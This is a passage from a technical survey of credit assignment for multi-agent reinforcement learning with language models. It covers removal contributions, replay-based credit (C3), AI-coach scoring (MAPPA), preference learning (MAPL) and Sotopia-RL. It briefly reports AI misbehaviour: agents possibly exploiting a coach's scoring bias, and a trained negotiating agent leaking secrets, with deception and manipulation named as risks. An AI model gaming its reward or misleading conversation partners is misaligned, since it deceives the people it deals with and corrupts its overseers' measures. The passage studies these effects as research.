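for all pairs of agents i and j and every group S without them. In words, agent j must add the same amount whether or not agent i is there. The two-switch door fails this test, because an agent adds nothing alone but adds 1 if its partner is there. A contribution must therefore depend on who else is present, and the only definition that adds up along every order of arrival is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value averages these differences. It can still serve as a training signal, but it can't reproduce the value of every group.

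Shared reward already pushes each agent in the right direction on average, so an accurate contribution signal can't improve that average direction. For example, an agent might answer correctly half the time, earning a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer then pushes the agent one unit towards right answers and a wrong answer has no effect, so the average push is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from both rewards changes them to 0.5 and −0.5. A right answer now pushes the agent half a unit towards right answers, and a wrong answer pushes it half a unit away from wrong answers and so towards right ones. The average push is still 0.5, but every update is the same size.

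In general, if G is the team's reward and B a baseline that doesn't depend on agent i's own output, then

E[Ψᵢ (G − B)] = ∇ᵢJ

where Ψᵢ is the direction that makes agent i's output more probable. Removing one agent from the full team gives a valid baseline, because the other agents' result without agent i can't depend on what agent i wrote. Smaller groups are less safe. If the method deletes several agents at once, the comparison no longer involves the real team, and the average direction may be wrong. Replacing the absent agents with their average behaviour, as COMA does for one agent, keeps the direction right for every group.

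What remains is noise. Ben-Gal and Tong show that the variance of an agent's update is

irreducible part + E[ω̄ᵢ (β − B\*)²] + E[ωᵢ ζ²]

Here β is the baseline in use, B\* the best available one, ζ the random error in the signal, ωᵢ the squared length of Ψᵢ, and ω̄ᵢ its average for the given prompt. A contribution signal helps if its baseline is closer to the best one and it doesn't add more error than it removes. Shared reward has a baseline of 0 and includes random variation from every other agent, so contribution signals should help more in larger teams.

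### Three agents and nine

Ben-Gal and Tong tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with agents built from the small language model Llama-3.2-3B. A script checked the final number in the answer the router picked. Before training, the agents solved 51% to 61% of the problems.

With three agents and a learned router, the exact removal contribution had 0.26 times the noise of shared reward early in training and 0.48 times at the end. But calculating it requires grading the answers that the router didn't pick. An estimate from the picked answers alone had 1.9 times the noise of shared reward early on and 15.4 times at the end. This estimate predicts what each agent would earn and divides the prediction error by the agent's chance of being picked, so an error is multiplied by 100 when that chance is 1%. A version without this division in the baseline, which predicts whether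 an answer is correct from how many of the other sampled answers give the same number, had 0.73 times the noise of shared reward, averaged over both stages.

The less noisy signal made no clear difference to training. Over seven runs of 500 updates, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.3 with the less noisy signal and 3.4 with the noisy estimate. These differences were within the variation between runs. All four predictions that Ben-Gal and Tong had registered for training failed.

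The experiment with nine agents was designed so that noise would affect the results. Each team had three untrained agents and six learners, in sets of three identical copies. In each set, one copy learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from an estimated removal contribution. The router picked at random, which kept the division in the removal estimate from producing extreme values. For one role, the removal estimate was 0.41 times as noisy as shared reward in a team of three and 0.09 times as noisy in a team of nine. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

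| Learning rate (× 10⁻⁵) | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 1 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 2 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |
| 4 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 |
| 8 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 |

The registered test covered the three lowest rates, where the copy trained on contributions beat the copy trained on shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. The best rate for contributions was twice the best rate for shared reward. With each signal at its best rate, the copy trained on contributions led by 5.5 points, though the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20.

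The contribution signal won 21 of 30 comparisons with winner-take-all, which isn't a clear win. Random selection removes winner-take-all's bias but keeps its noise low, so this design couldn't show the harm of rewarding agents for being selected. The result supports the narrower claim that less noise helps in a large team. The nine agents also never read each other's answers, so the experiment leaves out most of what makes credit hard to assign when agents work together.

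### Removing an agent from a conversation

In a system with a router, the other agents' answers are already available when one agent is removed. In a chain of language models, later agents' answers depend on the removed agent's message, so those agents must be rerun without it.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, measure contribution in a two-agent system, where a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer the same problem without the Thinker, and credits the Thinker with the difference between the two scores. This requires one extra Solver answer for every joint attempt.

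The same question makes no sense for the Solver, because deleting it leaves no answer to score. CCPO instead gives the Solver a mixture of the joint score and the solo score, with more weight on the joint score if the Thinker has usually been helpful. This mixture is a workable training signal but doesn't measure the Solver's contribution.

The Thinker's signal also has a problem. After rescaling the differences, CCPO compares the four attempts at each problem with their average. That comparison already adjusts for the problem's difficulty, and it does the same under shared reward. The solo answers don't depend on anything the Thinker wrote, so they can't help distinguish its four messages. If all four joint attempts succeed but the Solver alone succeeds only twice, the Thinker's messages in the two attempts where the Solver alone failed get the credit by luck.

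The results are correspondingly modest. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, CCPO beat shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points with four base models, a difference of 5 to 11 problems. On the smaller AMC23 set, it scored 15 points higher than shared reward with one model and 12.5 points lower with another. Each figure comes from a single run, and CCPO used more computation. Removing the Thinker after training lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 1.4 to 4.6 points, which shows that the Solver did use the Thinker's messages.

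*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) extends removal to a planner with several workers, all played by one language model with different prompts. Its method, SHARP, approximates the Shapley value by masking one worker at a time, which requires one further evaluation per worker instead of one for every group. Two workers that can substitute for each other therefore both get 0, like the two solvers above. Masking leaves the other agents' interactions unchanged, and these may already reflect what the masked worker wrote. If they do, the baseline depends on that worker's output, and Ben-Gal and Tong's guarantee no longer applies.

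SHARP calculates the planner's credit from the average of its workers' credits, counting negative credits as 0. A planner whose three workers earn 1, 0 and −1 therefore gets the same credit as one whose workers earn 1, 0 and 0, even though the first planner gave a task to a worker that did harm. Only the other parts of the reward, for a correct final answer and for valid tool use, could discourage the planner from assigning tasks this way.

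On four question-answering benchmarks that require searching, SHARP averaged 32.6%, against 30.8% for the best competing method, which gave all agents the same reward. The share of workers that made the result worse fell from 5.5% to 4.4%. Because SHARP also rewards valid tool use, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of its credit for individual workers.

### Replaying a run with one message changed

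Deletion compares a message with silence, which the later agents may never have had to deal with. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, compare it with other messages that the same agent might have written. Their method, C3, works as follows:

1. Keep everything the team wrote before the message in question.
2. Have the same agent write several alternatives from that point.
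3. For each alternative, let the later agents finish the task, several times if necessary.
4. Credit each alternative with its average result minus the average result of the others.

If one plan leads to a correct answer in three of four continuations and another in one of four, their credits are 0.5 and −0.5. This also works for the last agent, because it writes a different answer instead of being removed.

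Chen and colleagues show that deleting an agent shifts all the credits at one point in the run by the same amount, and that more sampling doesn't remove the shift. The shift leaves the ranking of one agent's messages unchanged, so that agent still learns in the right direction on average, which is consistent with the proof that deletion is a valid baseline. But the shift does matter to anyone comparing two agents' credits to decide which contributed more.

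#### Cost and accuracy

Crediting a message requires generating more messages when more agents come after it. For a Reasoner that writes a plan and an Actor that answers, C3 generated two plans and four answers to each, for 10 messages in total. Eight separate runs of both agents would take 16. In one comparison, C3 therefore used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, a standard method with a central critic. Crediting every message in a ten-agent chain, with four alternatives each and four continuations per alternative, would take 760 messages if no continuations were shared.

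Chen and colleagues describe the credit as exact because it has no systematic error, but estimating it from a handful of continuations can still leave a large random error. In the two-agent chain, the true success rates of alternative first messages had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, and the average of four continuations had a typical error of 15 points. In a ten-agent chain, whose first agent only restates the problem, the standard deviation was about 5 points and the typical error about 22. When the continuations were split into two halves and each half was used to rank the messages, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in the short chain and 0.01 in the long one.

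Where the messages do matter, replay ranks them much more accurately than prediction does. With four continuations per message in the two-agent chain, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 new continuations. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached only 0.29, and it still didn't match C3 when trained on four times as much data.

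With a script checking the answers during training, C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500. A method that gave every message in a run the same credit reached 74.5%, and MAPPO reached 69.3%, over five runs each. These experiments limited each message to 512 tokens (pieces of words). With a limit of 2,048, the untrained team scored 88.5%, and C3 raised that to only 89.5%. Much of C3's lead under the shorter limit may therefore come from learning to finish within it.

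#### When the record is incomplete

Replay avoids systematic error only if restoring the record restores everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues' agents read only the problem, fixed prompts and each other's messages, so restoring the text was enough. If an agent has changed a database or sent an email, restoring the conversation doesn't undo that action. Random events are less of a problem because the replay can draw them again from the same distribution, though this adds noise.

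*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out that feeding a text back into a model doesn't exactly restore even the model's own internal state. Zhang recommends running the same replay repeatedly to measure how much the results differ. The survey also proves that, without the hidden state, a record may not be enough to determine whether an action helped or hurt.

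An agent might use tool A whenever a server is up and tool B whenever it is down, and always succeed, while the record omits the server's state. Tool A might work in both states while B fails when the server is up, which would make A the better choice on average. Or B might work in both states while A fails when the server is down, which would make B better. Both possibilities produce the same record, so collecting more of it can't show which tool is better. To find out, someone has to restore the server to each state and try both tools.

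## AI feedback for training teams of language models

Replaying a run measures what one message contributed, but it takes many extra generations and a reliable way to score the final result. A stronger language model can instead read the record of a run and score each action. This takes one query per action and can work without an answer key, but nothing in the run confirms that the action mattered.

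### What training changes in a team

A team can share one set of model weights, with a different prompt for each role, or each role can have its own weights. Either way, training makes some of the text an agent wrote more probable and some less probable, including its messages to teammates and its tool calls, such as requests to run code. Teammates' messages and tool output serve only as input.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, compared shared and separate weights on maths and programming problems. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. Separate adapters learned faster and usually reached a higher peak. With a shared adapter, they averaged the training loss over each output's tokens first, so a 40-token verdict counted as much as a 4,000-token solution, and each of its tokens counted 100 times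 as much. On maths, the roles that wrote short final decisions therefore dominated the updates, and the roles that solved the problems learned slowly.

Separate adapters had a different problem when three agents had the same role. The adapter they shared received three optimisation steps for every one the other roles' adapters received, and on maths with the two larger models, accuracy peaked and then fell. In a test with one of these teams, merging the three steps into one delayed the decline.

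Some teams also have an orchestrator, a model that decides when to create sub-agents, what to delegate to each, how they communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Moonshot reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor. According to Zeng and colleagues, K2.5's sub-agents stay frozen during training because it would otherwise be unclear which agent to credit for a result. An orchestrator can be rewarded for things that no sub-agent controls, such as the time saved by working in parallel. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no published method that trains the decision to stop.

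### MAPPA: a score for every action

Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, trained teams of three agents with fixed roles and separate weights. In their method, MAPPA, a stronger language model acts as a coach:

1. The agents work on a task in a fixed order. Each takes one or more actions, and the system runs any code they write.
2. For each action, the coach receives the agent's role, the input the agent had, what it wrote, and any output or error message from its code.
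3. The coach returns a score from 0 to 10, which training rescales to between 0 and 1.
4. Each agent's weights change according to the scores of its own actions.

The coach can give a high score to an action in a run that fails. On one maths problem, an agent had the right idea but added a false assumption, tested the assumption against an example, dropped it, and then got stuck. The coach gave the agent 0.8 for the quality of its reasoning, whereas a reward based only on the final answer would have been zero.

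Zhang's survey of credit assignment describes two other methods that use a language model. In LLM-MCA, the model reads the whole interaction and assesses each agent in words. In QLLM, it writes a program that calculates each agent's credit.

#### Who gets the blame for a missing file

The agents in MAPPA's data science team pass their work along as files. A Data Engineer prepares the data, a Modeler trains a predictor, and an Analyst applies the predictor to the test data. If the Data Engineer doesn't save the prepared test data, the error appears only when the Analyst's code tries to load the file.

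The coach's prompt includes instructions for tracing such an error through the list of files that the earlier agents saved. If the test data is missing, the Data Engineer is at fault, and if the predictor is missing, the Modeler is. If both files exist, the fault is in the Analyst's own code. Li and colleagues call this implicit credit assignment, but for missing files the prompt lists the causes explicitly, so a short script could apply the same rule. Lin's rescue prompt similarly listed which rubble blocked which room.

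The coach is more useful for errors that no one listed in advance. In one run, the Data Engineer created new features after setting the list of columns to keep, so the next step would silently drop those features. The coach detected this and gave the agent a score of 0.6.

The prompt's scoring guide partly undoes the tracing. It gives 2 or 3 points to an agent whose code "crashed due to upstream failures" and 4 or 5 to one that tried but made errors in its own code. Under this guide, an Analyst would score lower for a colleague's missing file than for its own bug, although Li and colleagues intended to spare the downstream agent.

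#### From scores to weights

Training first subtracts a small penalty from each score if the agent has moved away from its original model. It then credits each action with its own score plus those of the agent's later actions in the same run:

Aₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

If an agent takes two actions that score 0.4 and 0.7, the first gets 1.1 and the second gets 0.7. As it stands, the formula favours taking more turns, because the first of three mediocre actions scoring 0.4 each gets 1.2, while a single excellent action scoring 0.9 gets only 0.9.

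Next, the algorithm subtracts the average of these totals over all agents and tasks in the batch and divides by their standard deviation. Actions with a positive result become more probable, and the rest become less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a probability by more than about 20% in one update.

GRPO, a widely used alternative, compares several answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues rejected it because only the first agent in a chain receives the same input every time. The input to each later agent depends on what the agents before it wrote.

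Comparing all agents with one average also has a drawback. Midway through training, the Analyst's average score was 7.2 and the Modeler's was 5.3, so ordinary actions tended to look good for the Analyst and bad for the Modeler. The result on baselines in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients* implies that a constant offset like this adds noise but doesn't change the average direction of learning. Zhang reports that work on another method, Dr. MAS, identified the shared average as a cause of unstable training. Dr. MAS compares each agent with its own average instead.

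#### Results on maths

The maths team consisted of a Problem Solver, a Code Executor and a Verifier, which gave the final answer. Li and colleagues trained it on 512 past problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the coach. They tested it on 30 AIME problems from 2025 and 32 problems from the easier AMC, with four attempts at each.

| Test | Agents | Before training | Best checkpoint | Gain in points |
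|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24.2% | 29.2% | 5.0 |
| AIME | Qwen3-4B | 49.2% | 66.7% | 17.5 |
| AMC | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.9% | 78.1% | 17.2 |
| AMC | Qwen3-4B | 78.1% | 85.9% | 7.8 |

Li and colleagues tested the team on these same problems every four training steps and reported the best result for each test, so they also used the test problems to choose the checkpoint. They acknowledge that this may make the gains look larger. A run of about 106 steps gives about 26 checkpoints to choose from. If every attempt had the same chance of success, which overstates the role of luck, picking the best of 26 would add roughly 7 to 9 points without any learning. That could explain two of the four gains, but the other two, each more than 17 points, are too large. Each result also comes from a single training run.

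The larger agents learned to use code more often and to write shorter answers. Each agent had a limit of about 4,000 tokens, so part of the larger agents' gain may come from finishing their answers within the limit, as with C3 in the previous section.

Li and colleagues didn't train a comparison team by rewarding only correct answers, so MAPPA's results don't show that scoring every action works better. They also gave the coach the correct answer when it scored the Verifier's last action, so the experiments don't test training without an answer key. They estimate that the coach cost $50 to $150 per run.

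#### The coach's higher scores for regression

The data science tasks came from DSBench, a set of Kaggle-style prediction problems. The team trained on 64 tasks and was tested on six, of which four were classification (predicting a category) and two were regression (predicting a number). The main text names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the coach, but the configuration table lists Gemini 3 Pro.

The table below shows how many test runs produced a valid result, and how much higher the coach scored each agent on regression than on classification.

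| | Before training | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful classification runs | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Successful regression runs | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Extra points for regression: Data Engineer | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| Extra points for regression: Modeler | 0.51 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Extra points for regression: Analyst | 1.80 | 1.17 | 0.77 |

Overall success rose from 50.0% to 66.7% by epoch 11. Success on classification then fell from 56.2% back to 43.8%, while the gains on regression remained. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to exploit the coach's preference for regression.

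The evidence for this is thin. The fall from 56.2% to 43.8% is a difference of two runs out of 16. Epoch 11 was also the best of 42 checkpoints, and results that follow a selected high are usually lower. The rise is uncertain for the same reason. If training had changed nothing and every run had an even chance of success, there would be a 96% chance of at least one of 42 checkpoints reaching 16 successes out of 24. The true figure is lower if some tasks are reliably easy and others reliably hard, but six tasks are too few to tell.

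Higher scores for regression are not necessarily a bias either. Regression runs succeeded more often, so some of the extra points may have been deserved. Some of the Analyst's extra points may come from the prompt, which caps the score according to the quality of the predictions. A classifier that guesses at random can get at most 3, while a regression model that always predicts the average can often get up to 8, because its typical error is 10% to 25% of the range for many bell-shaped quantities.

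The proposed mechanism is also incomplete, because the agents don't choose their tasks and so can't raise their scores by favouring regression. A fixed bonus for regression would again add only noise, though noise can harm training when there are few samples, because low scores push the agents away from whatever they tried on classification tasks. Real specialisation would require the coach to respond differently to the agents' behaviour in the two kinds of task, for example by recognising good work more reliably in regression. Comparing each action only with others on the same kind of task would show whether the bonus matters.

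The largest reported improvement in quality, a 47% reduction in regression error, is mostly due to more runs finishing, because the measure counts a failed run as a 50% error. Among successful runs, the average error fell only from 7.1% to 6.9% by epoch 11, and to 5.7% by epoch 21.

Li and colleagues propose giving a future coach its own scoring history, so that it could detect such imbalances. They also propose working backwards from the outcome to find which actions affected it, since the current coach may reward improvements that don't affect the result. They haven't tested either idea.

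### MAPL: comparing whole joint attempts

MAPPA scores single actions, while MAPL, the framework from *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, compares whole joint trajectories. MAPL needs only a team label for each pair of trajectories. Liu and colleagues describe the judge as a person or an AI, but in their experiments fixed scoring functions produced all the labels.

Each round of training has four steps:

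1. The agents attempt a task together, and the system records everything they write.
2. A comparator attempts the same task. This can be a copy of the current team, an earlier version or a different model. In the first round, the team simply makes a second attempt.
3. The scoring function rates both attempts. The higher one becomes the preferred trajectory, and ties are dropped.
4. Of 20 labelled pairs, the system keeps the four whose preferred trajectories scored highest, and trains the agents on these and on pairs from earlier rounds, which count for less.

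The last step uses more information than a preference label contains. If a judge only picks the better of two attempts, its choices don't identify the best of 20 winners, so a system with a real judge would need another measure to select pairs.

#### A reward model or a direct update

MAPL has two variants. MARLHF is the method described earlier that fits a reward model to team labels, here with four joint attempts at each task. MADPO extends direct preference optimisation to teams and needs no reward model. For two agents, its loss is

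−log σ(η(m₁ + m₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here mᵢ measures how much training has raised the probability of agent i's part of the preferred attempt relative to its part of the rejected one, and η is a constant set to 0.1. The formula adds the two terms because the probability of a joint attempt is the product of the agents' probabilities.

Both agents' updates have the same weight, σ(−η(m₁ + m₂)). If m₁ is 3 and m₂ is −1, the weight is 0.45. As in O-MAPL, there is no signal for how much each agent contributed, so the agent that did worse in the preferred attempt learns from it as strongly as the one that made it succeed.

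#### Four tasks and the main results

Liu and colleagues tested pairs of small Qwen models on four tasks. In the first, one agent writes a short summary of a Reddit post and the other writes a detailed one. In the second, one writes a helper function and the other writes the main program that should use it. In the third, the agents divide the function calls needed to answer a request. In the fourth, one plans the transport and hotels for a trip while the other plans meals and sights.

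The agents can work separately, each with only its own input, or centrally with shared information. In the centralised experiments, a single coordinator of about the pair's combined size writes all the parts. Averages over five runs were as follows, in percent:

| System | Summaries (score) | Code (tests passed) | Function calls (correct) | Travel (valid plans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents, untrained | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
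| Separate agents, MARLHF | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Separate agents, MADPO | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Coordinator, MARLHF | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 |
| Coordinator, MADPO | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 |
| Separate agents, MARLHF, coordinator as comparator | 56.4 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 62.4 |
| Separate agents, MADPO, coordinator as comparator | 74.9 | 16.5 | 11.1 | 40.6 |
| Separate agents trained on the true scores (MAGRPO) | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
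| Single model, untrained | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 |
| Single model, best training method for each task | 94.5 | 65.0 | 56.3 | 75.6 |

MARLHF improved the performance of separate agents on all four tasks. MADPO did better than MARLHF on summaries but made travel planning much worse than it was without training. The scoring function for summaries checks length, vocabulary and linking words but doesn't compare the summaries with the post, so the large gain may mean that the agents learned the right format and little else.

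The test sets for the other tasks are small, with 16 programming problems, 40 function-calling requests and 22 trips. Each programming problem accounts for more than six points of a run's score, so most of the small differences in that column mean little.

#### Fresh data

In ablations with separate agents, Liu and colleagues compared 80 pairs collected before training with 80 collected over four rounds as the agents improved. The fresh pairs raised MARLHF's result on function calls from 7.5% to 14.8% and MADPO's from 3.1% to 15.3%. On code, MARLHF rose from 46.4% to 59.7% and MADPO from 23.0% to 58.5%. Only MADPO on travel did slightly worse with fresh pairs, which fits its collapse late in training, when its newest attempts were its worst.

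Collecting more pairs in advance helped with summaries and function calls but not with code. The untrained agents rarely produced code in which one program used the other's function, so extra pairs mostly repeated the same failure, and one agent ended up doing all the work. The next section discusses this problem of coverage.

Reusing pairs from earlier rounds at a reduced weight gave the best results in most cases, and MARLHF benefited more than MADPO. By default, a pair from three rounds earlier kept 51% of its weight in MARLHF and less than 1% in MADPO. Liu and colleagues explain the difference by saying that MARLHF's reward model needs varied examples to rate new attempts, while MADPO's direct training mainly needs good examples to imitate.

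#### Larger comparators

A stronger comparator produces better attempts but often doesn't produce better training data, as the MARLHF and MADPO results below show.

| Comparator | Summaries | Code | Function calls | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as the agents | 86.3 / 92.9 | 61.0 / 58.8 | 22.7 / 15.6 | 70.5 / 41.5 |
| Twice the size | 66.9 / 61.3 | 48.8 / 49.2 | 18.8 / 3.8 | 56.4 / 43.2 |
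| Four times the size | 66.5 / 71.8 | 50.0 / 49.8 | 22.9 / 21.9 | 65.6 / 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.1 / 74.6 | 63.5 / 65.7 | 21.8 / 22.7 | 71.2 / 47.4 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to the small agents' inability to reproduce what the larger model wrote. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by far the strongest comparator, improved MADPO on every task except summaries. Summaries are also the task where the scoring function rewards a narrow format, which the agents' own attempts may match more easily than another model's.

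#### Centralised comparators

When a coordinator is the comparator, the separate agents learn from attempts that rely on information they don't have. Suppose a request needs function calls A and B. A coordinator can give the first agent A in some attempts and B in others, and give the second agent the other call, so both calls are always made. Separate agents that learn both patterns equally well choose independently, so half the time they both make the same call. O-MAPL's agents had the same difficulty when slow and fast walking were equally good.

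On code, training with a coordinator as the comparator lowered the agents' performance from 50.0% to 20.3% with MARLHF and 16.5% with MADPO. The coordinator was about twice the size of each agent, but size can't explain the whole drop, since separate comparators of twice the size led to about 49%. On the other tasks, the coordinator did better than the larger separate comparators in some cases and worse in others, so only the code results clearly show harm from coordination that the agents couldn't reproduce.

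#### Critics and team size

Errors in a learned reward also change which training algorithm works best. When trained on the true scores, a method with a central critic produced valid travel plans 84.3% of the time, more than any other method. When trained on MARLHF's learned reward, its rate was 37.5%, compared with 70.5% for the simpler method that averages over attempts. The critic learns values from a reward model that is wrong in places and changes every round, so the errors build up.

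Adding a third agent lowered MARLHF's result on function calling from 22.7% to 18.4% but raised it on the travel task from 70.5% to 72.6%. The travel task splits naturally into transport, meals and sights. In function calling, the third agent had no distinct job, and the reward model had to judge a longer record with the same number of labels.

### When the agents want different things

MAPPA and MAPL assume a common goal. In Sotopia, a simulated social environment, two language models converse, each with a goal the other can't see. They may have to negotiate, persuade each other or cooperate. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used AI feedback to train one model for such conversations.

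GPT-4o generated conversations with itself in 100 scenarios. After each one ended, it rated how much every utterance helped the speaker, on a scale from 0 to 1. The utterance's reward is this rating times the speaker's final score for the conversation. For example, a rating of 0.5 and a final score of 9 out of 10 give a reward of 4.5. GPT-4o rated utterances this way for several qualities, and training used the average of the rescaled rewards for three of them: reaching the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge.

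A reward model then learned to predict these rewards from the conversation up to that point, because the rest doesn't exist yet during training. The agent, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, improved one utterance at a time.

Reinforcement learning worked better when GPT-4o read the whole conversation before rating each utterance. On 14 difficult scenarios, training with these ratings raised the agent's score for reaching its goal from 6.76 to 7.81. When GPT-4o rated each utterance without seeing what followed, the score after training was 6.69. Giving every utterance the conversation's final score lowered it to 5.61, so a reward that doesn't distinguish between utterances can leave an agent worse than it was before reinforcement learning.

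GPT-4o supplied the training labels and also the test scores, so the agent may have learned what GPT-4o likes. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with four other models, which all saw an improvement, and with people, who saw a smaller one:

| Trained agent | GPT-4o's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Rewarded for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
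| Rewarded for all three qualities | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Adding the two other qualities raised the scores given by GPT-4o by 0.60 and those given by people by 0.09. The fully trained agent's utterances also grew from 37 words to 77. Language models often rate longer answers higher, which might explain why several of them rated the agent as improved while people's ratings barely changed.

The agent also became worse at keeping secrets. Its secrecy score on the full set of 90 scenarios fell from −0.09 to −0.61, where 0 means it gave nothing away. Secrecy wasn't one of the three qualities that training rewarded, but learning things and building relationships were, and sharing a secret can help with both.

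The goal score measures only how well an agent achieves its own goal. The main results include no score for the partner's goal, so they don't show whether an agent finds agreements that are good for both sides or just gets its own way. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help a negotiator win and list manipulation as a risk of using such agents. The relationship reward may discourage the crudest tactics, but a partner who doesn't notice the deception may still enjoy the conversation.

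### Would a single model have done as well?

A team uses more computation than one model answering once, so outperforming the untrained team isn't enough to justify using a team. Liu and colleagues trained single models for comparison, but Li and colleagues didn't. On function calls, Liu and colleagues' best single model beat every version of MAPL by at least 8 points. MAPL's best results on code and travel were each 0.8 points above the best single model, and both came from the coordinator, which is itself one model. The separate agents' advantage was speed, because they made about one function call each, in parallel, while a single model made about 2.5.

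In the most careful comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes both alone and in three kinds of team. In the first kind, an evaluator reads a generator's answer and can send it back for revision. In the second, three agents answer independently and a fourth combines their answers. The third has an orchestrator that writes a plan, three workers, and an agent that writes the final answer. A script checked the final answers and every role received the same reward, so training involved no AI feedback.

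With separate weights for each role, the teams compared as follows with one answer from the single trained model on maths, in percentage points:

| Model size | Evaluator and generator | Voting | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | +8.2 | −2.8 | +4.7 |
| 1.7B | +7.6 | +1.0 | +5.5 |
| 4B | +8.6 | +1.6 | +1.4 |

The teams had several attempts at each problem, though, and the single model had one. For a fairer test, Zeng and colleagues put copies of the single trained model into every role of the team, with no further training. These copies matched or beat the trained voting and orchestrator teams. Only the evaluator and generator team, with separate weights, still beat them, at all three model sizes on maths and at the two smaller sizes on programming. Each team had only one training run, and Zeng and colleagues treat differences under about 2 points as ties.

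The evaluator and generator succeeded because they adapted to each other. Answers could be at most 5,120 tokens long, and most wrong first attempts hit this limit before finishing. The evaluator learned to send back unfinished answers. The generator learned to finish on the first turn mainly when its answer was likely to be right, and otherwise to finish on the next.

Much of this benefit does not require training a team. At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that sends back every unfinished answer worked about as well as the trained evaluator, and letting the single model write a longer answer closed most of its gap with the team. The generator's skill at continuing its own work was harder to replace. With the same fixed rule, the generator clearly beat the single trained model at 1.7B, though it also took more turns.

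In theory, a team can also learn from fewer examples than a single model. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, analyse a task that splits into parts, each with its own agent and reward. If the parts are independent, the hardest one determines how many examples the team needs. If each part depends on those before it, the difficulties add up and the team's advantage shrinks.

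The voting team doesn't fit this description, because each of the three voters solves the whole problem. MAPL's programming task does have two parts, but they depend on each other, because a helper function is useful only if the main program calls it correctly. Su and Wu show that treating dependent parts as independent can still reduce the number of examples needed, if the separate rewards stay close enough to the reward for the whole task.

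## Which joint trajectories the data must contain

An agent that learns offline can evaluate only the behaviour that its dataset represents. Recordings of excellent teamwork are usually not enough to determine whether a joint policy is an equilibrium, because that depends on what an agent would get by acting differently, which such recordings rarely show.

Suppose two agents each choose A or B, once and at the same time. The table gives their payoffs in two different games.

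| First agent, second agent | Payoffs in game 1 | Payoffs in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B, B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A, B | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| B, A | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

In game 1, an agent gets 1 more from A than from B whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is (A,A). In game 2, B is better by the same amount, so the only equilibrium is (B,B). If the dataset contains only (A,A) and (B,B), every agent gets 1 in every recorded outcome. Each preference label is then equally likely to favor either outcome in both games, so no number of labels is enough to tell which game the agents are playing, even though the dataset contains the equilibrium of each.

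Randomising doesn't help either. If the agents play A with probabilities p and q, the Nash gap is (1 − p) + (1 − q) in game 1 and p + q in game 2. The two gaps add up to 2, so the gap is at least 1 in one of the games.

Comparing (A,B) with (B,B), where only the first agent's action differs, distinguishes the two games. Switching from B to A raises that agent's payoff from 1 to 2 in game 1 and lowers it from 1 to 0 in game 2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agent's label favours (A,B) 73% of the time in game 1 and 27% of the time in game 2. The majority of eleven such labels identifies the right game about 95% of the time.

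Each of these labels has to be about one agent. All four outcomes in the table have a total payoff of 2, so team labels based on the total would be random even if the dataset contained every outcome. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for agents that form groups, where coarser feedback requires stricter coverage.

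For a single agent, the data only needs to cover a good policy. The learner can assume the worst about unfamiliar actions, avoid them, and do about as well as that policy. When two agents have their own interests, one agent's caution doesn't stop the other from taking an unfamiliar action.

### Three kinds of coverage

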